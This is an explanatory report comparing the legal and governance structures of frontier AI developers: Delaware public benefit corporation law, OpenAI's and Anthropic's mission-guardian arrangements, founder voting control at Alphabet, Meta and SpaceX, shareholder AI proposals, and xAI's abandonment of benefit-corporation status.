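# Corporate governance structures of frontier AI developers: shareholder, capped-profit, benefit-corporation and guarantee-company models compared

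## The legal forms and the powers that come with them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who runs the company, in whose interest, and who can object. Some of these rules are in statute and others are in each company's own documents. Most large companies use a standard form in which stockholders own the company and elect directors to run it for them, but several AI developers chose other structures. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019, and reorganized that arm in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Anthropic combined the public benefit form with a trust that elects directors. After Google bought it, DeepMind planned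 to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta stayed with ordinary shares.

The founders who chose unusual legal forms cited safety as a reason, because they did not want investors alone to decide how a powerful system is used. A legal form can serve that purpose only if it gives people other than investors real power, such as the power to appoint, sue or veto. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, so Delaware law governs most of the arrangements discussed here.

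### From a share to a decision about a model

Stockholders exercise power through elections, and owning stock does not give them the right to halt a training run. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors every year, and each share carries one vote unless the charter (the certificate of incorporation a company files with the state to form itself) provides otherwise. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so a single vote is enough to elect a director in an uncontested election. If 13 months pass with no meeting and no date set for one, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election.

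The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board the authority to run the company, though a charter may give particular powers to someone else. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, on which terms end in different years. Stockholders need cause to remove its directors unless the charter provides otherwise. Unless the charter forbids it, holders with enough votes can also act without a meeting or advance notice by signing a document. The Delaware General Assembly amended this consent rule in *Chapter 256* of its 2020 laws.

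*The Delaware Way*, an explanation on the State of Delaware's website, lists hiring and firing executives and overseeing long-term plans among the board's tasks. Executives and their staff make most of the other decisions, including what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. A board can insist on approving releases, but general corporate law doesn't oblige it to. Directors who dislike a decision can ask questions, overrule the chief executive or dismiss him, but the power to dismiss is weaker if staff and investors side with him. For example, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

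In an ordinary start-up, investors sit close to the top of this chain. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which carry special rights and often better economic terms than common stock, and insist on board seats. Together these firms often hold most of the votes, so they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. In one California case they cite, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60 percent of the start-up NetScaler, and the founder with 3 percent. Anyone who founded an AI company on standard terms and needed a great deal of outside money could expect to give up some ownership and control in the same way.

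### Votes and profits can come apart

A share combines a claim on profits with a vote, but Delaware lets a company separate the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a charter may create multi-class stock, in which each class has full, limited or no voting rights and its own right to dividends. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder has about 53 percent of the votes (100 million of 190 million) but a claim on a tenth of the profits, and can elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects.

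A charter can separate control from investment still further. It may let one class of stock elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. It may also give one director more votes than another, or make voting power depend on an outside event, such as a date passing or a decision by a named body. A company can use these provisions to give control of a majority of its board to people who have almost nothing invested in it.

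A special class of Anthropic shares lets the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, but carries only a very small financial claim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed this structure as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees of this kind are mission guardians, meaning people who have power over a company's board or policy, were not chosen by investors, and are responsible for protecting the company's purpose.

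Ownership percentages reported in the news are therefore a much better guide to financial stakes than to control. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI's for-profit company at roughly 27 percent and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's at about 26 percent. The Foundation still appoints and removes the company's directors.

### The forms themselves

A share company is a corporation whose stockholders own it, elect its directors and receive its profits. Its directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it is run for. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the company and its stockholders ahead of their own interests. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. *The Delaware Way* explains that the business judgment rule keeps judges from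 second-guessing a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, and that only gross negligence counts as a failure of care. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter also allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, write that the business judgment rule has always given directors of an ordinary company some leeway for social responsibility, but that they must ultimately aim at the value of the enterprise. When they sell control of the company, they must seek the best price, under a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. A board that delays a risky AI model because it fears lawsuits, regulators or the loss of customers is therefore making an ordinary business judgment, and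 a court would very probably not interfere. The board faces a legal problem if it gives up stockholders' money for the sake of outsiders and says so. This problem is narrower than people often assume when they say that ordinary companies "must maximize profit", which limits what any alternative form can add.

A nonprofit corporation may earn money, but it has no owners and may not distribute profits. In Delaware it is normally a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders. The members can elect the governing body, but the founding documents may deny some or all of them a vote, and the corporation remains valid even if it has no members. If nobody else has a vote, the sitting directors usually choose their successors. OpenAI's 2015 charter, which Latsonas quotes, stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and dedicated its property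 irrevocably to safe AI research. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to hold a nonprofit to its purpose, so enforcement falls mostly to state attorneys general, who have many charities to oversee.

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners invest money and mostly stay out of management. A limited liability company (LLC) is run by its members or by managers they choose. Both forms are governed by a private agreement, which Delaware allows to divide money and power in almost any way and even to reduce or remove fiduciary duties. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI used this freedom to cap investors' returns at a set multiple and promise the excess to the nonprofit, at first through a partnership, OpenAI LP, and by 2023 through an LLC, OpenAI Global. The Delaware Code's *Statutory Public Benefit Limited Partnerships* subchapter provides for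 limited partnerships with a public purpose.

A company limited by guarantee is a British form with members instead of shareholders. Each member promises a small sum, often one pound, toward the company's debts if it is wound up. The company has no shares to sell, which suits charities and clubs but makes it very hard to raise billions from investors. DeepMind planned to take this form while Google continued to fund it.

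A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. Like other for-profit corporations, it has stockholders, dividends and elections. People often confuse PBCs with B Corps, but a company can be either, both or neither. B Corp is a revocable certification that a private body, B Lab, awards to businesses that meet its social and environmental standards. PBC status comes from the company's charter and binds its directors with or without certification. A PBC's charter or bylaws may require outside certification, but Delaware law does not.

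### The Delaware statute, section by section

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and the current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law. Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to PBCs except where those sections add to it or depart from it. PBC status changes what directors must consider, but the rules described above on elections, removal and classes of stock still apply, so the status does not change who chooses them.

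Under section 362 the charter must name at least one specific public benefit, defined broadly as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to name something narrower than doing good in general, such as getting nutritious meals to schoolchildren. They also think the named benefit is the part of the duty that directors can most easily be held to. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Unlike the number of school meals delivered, the long-term benefit of humanity has no agreed measure, so a stockholder would struggle to prove that directors had abandoned it.

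Sections 362 and 364, and part of 366, also require a PBC to identify itself as one in the heading of its charter, on its share certificates and in its notices of stockholder meetings, so that investors know what they are buying.

The core is section 365. Directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
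- the public benefit that the charter names.

The statute ranks none of them and supplies no formula. A board may give safety great weight one year and little the next.

Section 365 then protects directors in several ways. They owe no duty to outsiders based on an interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning stock in the company does not make a director interested unless it would create a conflict in an ordinary corporation, so a director with a large shareholding can vote on whether to postpone a lucrative release and still count as disinterested. Unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when deciding who pays damages,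 so the usual charter clause excusing carelessness covers it. Zeberkiewicz (2020), in *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*, notes that this last protection became the default in 2020, and that companies previously had to write it into their charters to have it.

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those affected. The statement must cover the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, the facts measured by those standards, and an assessment of success. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. The people with the strongest interest in an AI developer's statement mostly own no stock, so they may never see it.

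Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2 percent. In a company worth $100 billion whose shares all have equal value, plaintiffs would need $2 billion worth of shares while it is private and $2 million worth after it lists. A private AI company can therefore be a PBC for years while only its founders and a few of its largest investors own enough shares to enforce the duty, and they are not the shareholders most likely to object that it gives too much weight to profit.

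The vote needed to adopt or drop PBC status has fallen over time. Until 2020, a corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Stockholders who opposed a conversion could often demand appraisal, in which a court set a fair value for their shares and the company had to pay it in cash. Zeberkiewicz notes that few private companies were willing to take that risk. The 2020 amendments, which the governor approved on July 16, removed both obstacles. A majority of the voting stock is now enough for either change unless the charter requires more, though stockholders may still have appraisal rights if the company makes the change through a merger.

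The reform made it easier, to the same degree, to become a PBC or to stop being one. A company that wants to keep its public purpose even if its stockholders change their minds must add its own protection, such as a charter provision requiring a higher vote or a class of stock whose holders must agree to the change. The remaining part of section 363 bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become part of one by merger. Section 368 leaves the law for all other corporations unchanged.

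### What a court could and could not order

A stockholder who clears the threshold still has to show a serious failure by the directors. On Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's reading, she could allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, had pursued it so feebly that they were consciously disregarding it, or had made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, she could seek only an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it), not money.

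A judge could, in principle, block a merger or delay a product release that a board had approved without considering the public at all, and could presumably order a company to produce an overdue statement. But a judge could not replace the board's balance of interests with a new one, order the board to put safety above returns when the charter does not, or make honest directors pay damages for weighing those interests badly. The PBC statute also gives people injured by an AI system no claim of their own. They would have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

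No Delaware court had ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) identifies the company as MPower Financing, a private PBC. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) set out the facts in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. MPower needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. An independent committee of directors negotiated the deal, which gave the investors debt convertible into stock. Conversion would raise their share of the company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, chiefly because they believed the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer.

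Cook dismissed the claims. He held that directors of a PBC who sell control need not aim solely at the best value for stockholders, because they must balance stockholders' interests with others. He then applied the protection in section 365(b) and read its last condition to require only that the decision not amount to waste, a very low bar in Delaware law. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the plaintiffs hurt their case by attacking the decision on price without challenging how the committee balanced the other interests. Cook added that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee anyway under Delaware's general protection for conflicted transactions.

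Simmerman and colleagues conclude that PBC boards which act on good information and without conflicts should enjoy significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advises companies on these structures and helped design Anthropic's trust, so they have some interest in the form's reputation, but their conclusion follows from the ruling. The ruling helps a board that turns down money for safety, and it would equally help one that did the reverse, because section 365(b) covers any decision that involves balancing the interests, whichever interest lost. No stockholder has yet sued directors for pursuing revenue and neglecting the public.

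In late August 2026, Latsonas complained that Delaware courts had still not defined what the balance requires, and predicted that PBCs would enjoy a good reputation while putting shareholders first. *Drakes Landing*, issued a month earlier, only partly resolves his complaint, since Cook ruled on what directors are free not to do and did not need to define a proper balance. Greg Curtis, who directs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, itself a PBC, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" because it gives boards several aims to invoke and lets them report on themselves.

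Latsonas also suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI strayed from its purpose. That is right for the nonprofit, but for the PBC's balancing duty it is harder to square with section 367, whose wording bars any action by plaintiffs who own too little stock. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did win terms from OpenAI in 2025, but their leverage came from the charitable mission of the nonprofit that controlled it. Anthropic has never been a charity, and no attorney general has the same leverage over it. More precedent will probably come, as the law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or about to be, and the $2 million threshold applies to publicly traded companies.

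### Why AI developers left the ordinary form

The case against an ordinary share company begins with externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn and pay out, so it need not fall when an AI system causes harm that nobody can make the company pay for. Very large harms make this problem worse, because stockholders are not normally liable for a corporation's debts. They can lose only what they invested, while their possible gains have no such limit. An investor might therefore sensibly favor a gamble that the people living with its results would refuse.

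OpenAI's 2015 announcement, which Latsonas quotes, gave its aim as "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders," and in 2017 Altman told an interviewer that he never wanted to be making decisions to benefit shareholders. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful and saw that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain the companies building it. They intended internal governance to provide some of that restraint.

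In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and Altman said that fundraising as a nonprofit had fallen short. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and investors who put in billions expect a return and usually some say in how the company earns it. Each unusual structure since then has been an attempt to raise capital without giving investors that influence.

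Anthropic's special legal form matters only when safety and commercial success conflict, for instance when a model is ready to sell and the safety staff want to wait another two months. Anthropic's lawyers report a more comfortable view, that the two support each other and that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This may be partly true, since an unknown company does not set standards. But if it were always true, an ordinary board pursuing profit would make the safe decision anyway, and Anthropic would not have needed a special form.

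Fan and Nguyen doubt that companies should be left to design their own governance structures. They ask whether companies that write grand public aims into their structure end up neglecting ordinary good governance, and they would prefer a law requiring every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. The committee's members would still be directors chosen by whoever elects the board.

### Six questions for every company

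A company's legal form only partly determines who controls it. Two public benefit corporations can differ completely in who elects the board, and one founder can have full control of an ordinary share company. A useful way to compare companies is to ask the same six questions about each and look for the answers in its charter, bylaws and contracts before its press releases.

1. Who chooses and removes the directors? Removal matters as much as choice, since a director whom investors can dismiss tomorrow has reason to listen to them today.
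2. Whom must the directors serve: the stockholders, a charitable purpose, or several interests in a balance of their own making?
3. Who can enforce this? The person needs a right to sue, enough information to know when to use it, and some motive.
4. Who can change the structure, by what vote, and do the mission guardians have to agree?
5. Who takes the profits, and is there a point at which the investors' share stops growing?
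6. Who can stop a release? A power to replace the board next spring is of little use against a model that goes on sale on Thursday.

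## Companies run for shareholders: Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary shareholder-owned companies that develop advanced AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026. None of the four has mission guardians or is a public benefit corporation. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX through multi-class stock, while Microsoft's votes are spread among many shareholders.

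### Microsoft: many owners and no controller

Each Microsoft share carries one vote. The largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the votes, and they hold most of those shares for investors in their funds. No single holder can choose the board. A group of large holders could replace it, but organizing a campaign is expensive and each fund would get only a small part of any benefit. The board's own nominees therefore normally stand unopposed and win.

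When share ownership is dispersed, an outsider with a good argument can still gain influence. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1 percent of Microsoft, obtained the right to a board seat because other large shareholders might have backed it in a contested board election. ValueAct wanted better financial results. An investor worried about AI safety could try the same approach, but would have to persuade the same fund managers.

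### How founders keep control

Alphabet has three classes of stock. Class A carries one vote a share, Class B carries ten and Class C carries none. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of company filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 52.7 percent of the votes in April 2026. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal to end this arrangement listed by the investor network PRI, puts the founders' ownership at less than 11 percent. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which it can issue without diluting the founders' voting power. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet. DeepMind's founders sought more autonomy for it, but it never got shareholders or a vote of its own.

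Some Meta shares carry one vote each and others carry ten. The share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that the ten-vote shares make up 13.5 percent of the stock and 61 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the ten-vote shares.

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with the same two kinds of share. Its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), projected 7.38 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.70 billion Class B shares with ten votes each after the offering, for a total of 64.3 billion votes. Musk would hold 0.85 billion Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares, excluding shares he had only an option to buy. He would therefore own 46 percent of the stock and cast 53.0 billion votes, or 82 percent of the total.

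| Company | Controlling holders | Share of the stock | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | – | – |
| Alphabet (April 2026) | Page and Brin | Less than 11% | 52.7% |
| Meta (April 2026) | Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% |
| SpaceX (June 2026) | Musk | About 46% | About 82% |

Fortune (2026) reported on an investors' letter that put Musk's share of the votes at 79 percent, and a later letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, put it at 88.4 percent. Neither figure is consistent with the share counts in the prospectus.

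SpaceX's charter also protects Musk's control in a second way, which does not depend on his total votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. A Class B share generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it, so the class shrinks as Musk sells. Other people hold only about 0.48 billion Class B shares, and Musk needs to keep only enough to outvote them. He could therefore sell more than nine-tenths of his stock, keep less than 4 percent of the company, and still choose most of the board. The charter also lets Class B shares pass to relatives and family trusts without losing their ten votes each, so his heirs could inherit control.

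Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, also planned a special founder share for its listing. In China, the AI developer DeepSeek is an ordinary for-profit company. Reports on its ownership in early 2025 said that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it. It was privately held at the time, so there were no public shareholders who could object to his control.

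### What shareholders have asked for on AI

A shareholder who wants a company to treat AI risk differently can put a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting. Federal rules have long let holders do this with a few thousand dollars' worth of stock. Most resolutions are requests to the board, which can ignore them even if they pass. Shareholders also vote on them only once a year, long after many decisions about particular models. Alphabet's shareholders had no vote in February 2025 when Google revised its AI principles to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

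In 2024, shareholder proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation won less than a fifth of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft has no bloc of founder-held votes to defeat such proposals, and in December 2024 a proposal for a report on how it obtains data to train AI won more than a third of the votes. A 2025 proposal at Alphabet for a report on oversight of the data used in AI won 12.3 percent.

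Meta's shareholders voted on two AI proposals in May 2026, and Alphabet's voted on four in June. The table below gives the results and an estimate of what they would have been without the founders' votes.

| Proposal in 2026 | Votes in favor | Without the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
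| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

Neither company publishes results by class of share, so the last column has to be calculated. For the first Meta proposal, Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 503.7 million votes in favor and 4,446.9 million against. The governance blog corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, uses the proxy statement, the document Meta sends to shareholders before a meeting, to put Zuckerberg's votes at 3,418.9 million, and subtracts them from the votes against. That leaves 1,028.1 million against, so 32.9 percent of the remaining votes were in favor.

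The method assumes that Zuckerberg voted no. This is a safe assumption because almost every ten-vote share was represented at the meeting, and the votes in favor and abstentions together total far fewer than the votes he holds. The same reasoning applies to Page and Brin. The Alphabet figures here exclude only those two founders' votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes all Class B votes, including those of other holders, so it reports somewhat higher support, such as 37.6 percent for the proposal on AI data.

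Every AI proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes, which weakens the idea that founders are holding back safety-minded investors. Founders do overrule outside shareholders on voting rights. Without the founders' votes, proposals for one vote per share would have passed with about 79 percent support at Alphabet and 85 percent at Meta. Outside shareholders are therefore willing to oppose management, but most did not do so over AI.

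The six proposals also made mild requests, for reports, an assessment and a change to a committee's charter. None asked a company to delay a model or let outsiders test it before release. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, sponsored Alphabet's data proposal, and a Canadian church pension plan sponsored the one on committee oversight. The supporting statement for the latter, listed as PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, argued that formal oversight would make harm less likely and reduce the eventual cost of remedying it. An ordinary board is free to accept this kind of argument because it concerns protecting the company's value.

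Founders' votes can also affect what reaches the ballot in later years. Federal rules let a company exclude a proposal if a similar one recently won less than 5 percent of the vote, including the founders' votes. The proposal on committee oversight won 3.7 percent of all votes but about 9 percent of those the founders did not hold, so Alphabet may be able to exclude it next time because of the founders' opposition.

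Resolutions can have some influence without passing, although the evidence at Alphabet is thin. The company created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited the new committee when opposing the proposal on committee oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case where a proposal may have influenced the company. The committee met once in 2025, and Alphabet may well have had other reasons for creating it.

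### Votes against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they hold responsible. Under the rules in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a candidate needs a majority of the votes present. A sitting director who falls short is expected to offer to resign, but the board may refuse. The founders' votes make it unlikely that a director will fall short. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, received the lowest support of any candidate in 2026, at 85 percent.

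John Elkann kept his seat on Meta's board despite losing the vote among outside shareholders. He won 82.7 percent of all votes, but only 44.6 percent after corpgov excluded Zuckerberg's. Outside shareholders probably opposed him because he had missed more than a quarter of the previous year's meetings. Since they could not remove him over attendance, they would probably also struggle to remove a director for approving an unsafe model.

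### Suits for failed oversight

The Caremark standard, named after a 1996 Delaware decision about a health care company, allows shareholders to sue directors who fail to oversee the business. A plaintiff must prove either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system that would bring serious risks to their attention, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Both count as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty, so the usual charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect the directors. The case is a derivative suit, meaning that the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

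The judge who set out the standard called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. For two decades hardly any plaintiffs got past the first stage. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although the business depended on safe food. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit over Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

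By analogy, the board of a company that sold powerful AI models would be exposed to liability if it had no regular way of hearing about dangerous test results. It would be much safer if it received the results, discussed them and released the model anyway, because courts treat a considered decision to take a business risk as a matter of judgment. The standard therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up committees and keep good minutes, but a weaker reason to decide cautiously.

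These claims also require that the company itself suffered a loss, so harm that falls only on outsiders is not enough. They are strongest when directors ignored breaches of the law, but little specific law covers much of what an AI developer does. Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025 over claims that they had let the company violate a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and they settled on the second day. Founder control did not stop that suit, but the plaintiffs had a binding order from a regulator to rely on, and few safety promises by AI developers have the same force.

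Alphabet and Meta are Delaware companies, so the standard applies to them directly. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where courts often look to Delaware decisions. SpaceX chose to incorporate in a state with different rules.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

xAI had a public purpose in its charter for little more than a year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, traced the filings in its AI Safety Index. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, in April. Its new purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall.

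Nevada's statute requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider employees, customers, communities and the environment as well as stockholders. It also requires the company to publish annual benefit reports, though these may omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. Members of the public cannot sue if the company fails to produce a public benefit.

xAI ended this status in May 2024, after 13 months, by amending its charter again. Under the model law on which Nevada based its statute, such an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each class of stock. That is a higher bar than Delaware's simple majority, but it still leaves the decision entirely to stockholders. No regulator has to approve the change, and a private company need not announce it. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round that month, although the timing does not prove that investors asked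 for the amendment.

xAI ended its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024. The filing was public, but hardly anyone looked for it for more than a year. In November 2024 xAI joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and still described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, it did so again in May 2025. CNBC reported the change of status that August.

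By then xAI had bought X, Musk's social media company, in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined business on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's prospectus treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both parties. xAI had already dropped its public purpose before either merger, and SpaceX did not restore it. SpaceX's shares began trading on Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Investors could now buy a stake in xAI's models only together with SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

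### What SpaceX leaves to outside shareholders

Class A shareholders have the same right to dividends as Musk, although SpaceX does not plan to pay any. They can sell their shares, and they receive the accounts and other disclosures that every listed company must publish. Their other rights are much weaker than those of shareholders in Alphabet or Meta.

SpaceX's charter takes away the board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he holds more than 90% of those votes. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. If SpaceX's directors thought Musk was about to release a dangerous model, they could object or resign, but they could not fire him.

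SpaceX is also allowed to operate without a majority of independent directors, because Nasdaq exempts companies in which one shareholder controls the election of directors. Its charter allows Musk to run competing businesses and to take some opportunities elsewhere without offering them to SpaceX first. He also runs Tesla, which works with SpaceX on AI projects.

The other restrictions come from Texas law, which applies because SpaceX moved its incorporation there from Delaware in February 2024. In 2025, Texas gave companies several new powers against shareholders, and SpaceX adopted them in its bylaws.

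- Derivative suits: only holders of at least 3 percent of the shares can bring one. At the offering price that was about $53 billion of stock. In an ordinary Delaware company, a holder of one share can sue.
- Proof: a plaintiff must show that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A board that simply never set up any oversight of its AI models would be much harder to sue than under the Caremark standard.
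- Courts: shareholders must bring nearly all claims, including those under federal securities law, in the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback if another court refuses to send the case there. They cannot join together in a class action or ask for a jury. SpaceX told investors that parts of this arrangement were untested and that a court might refuse to enforce them.
- Resolutions: a sponsor must hold its shares for six months and ask for support from holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Since everyone but Musk has only about 18 percent, every sponsor would have to solicit Musk himself.

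The prospectus is inconsistent about how much stock a shareholder needs to file a resolution. One passage requires 3 percent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion, and another requires either $1 million in stock or 3 percent. A church pension plan filed a resolution on AI oversight at Alphabet, but none could do so at SpaceX under the first requirement. Some could under the second, but Musk would still decide the result.

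The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, asked SpaceX to drop most of these terms before it listed. If SpaceX insisted on unequal votes, the council wanted them to end after seven years unless each class of shareholders agreed to extend them. Its objections concerned investors' rights, and it did not ask for protections for people SpaceX's AI might affect.

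Investors bought the shares despite the terms. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) reports that the offering raised $75 billion, the most in history, and that the price rose 19 percent on the first day. An article in the Texas Lawbook described the listing as a test of investors' right to knowingly make a bad bargain. That is a reasonable defense of the terms for buyers, since the prospectus set them out at length, but it does not extend to people who never bought shares.

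### Is the ordinary form good enough?

One argument for the ordinary share company is that its directors answer to a single group and have a fairly clear measure of success. Critics of the public benefit corporation complain that its directors can justify almost any decision by pointing to one of the interests they have to balance. The argument for the ordinary share company has some weight at Microsoft, because shareholders who dislike the results can realistically replace the board. It has less weight at Alphabet and Meta. At SpaceX, the directors are accountable to only one shareholder, who is also the chief executive they are supposed to supervise.

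Companies run for shareholders are also good at raising money. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025 and paid for it with cash from its businesses. SpaceX planned to spend part of its $75 billion on computing for AI. But raising money is no longer a clear advantage of this form, since Anthropic filed for its own stock market listing in October 2026 as a public benefit corporation.

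Public disclosure may be the most underrated benefit, though it comes from being listed on a stock market. A listed company generally has to report a change to its charter within days, so it could not have dropped a public purpose as quietly as xAI did. Shareholders can also see exactly how many votes a proposal received, which makes calculations like those above possible. A listed public benefit corporation has the same disclosure duties, but a private share company does not.

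Some people defend founder control because a founder with a majority of the votes can accept lower profits for years without fear of losing his job, and could hold back a risky model even if every other shareholder demanded its release. Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, also suggest that investors have not suffered. Technology companies that listed with several classes of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison probably overstates the benefits of the structure, because the founders most able to demand extra votes are those whose companies investors already want most. It also covers only three years. Bebchuk and his coauthor Kobi Kastiel argue, according to a summary in National Law Review, that the benefits of founder control fade with time while the drawbacks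 of a leader who can't be removed grow.

Founder control is a problem for AI safety because it protects reckless decisions as well as cautious ones. The charters of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX do not require founders to use their votes for the public's benefit, and nobody else can make them do so.

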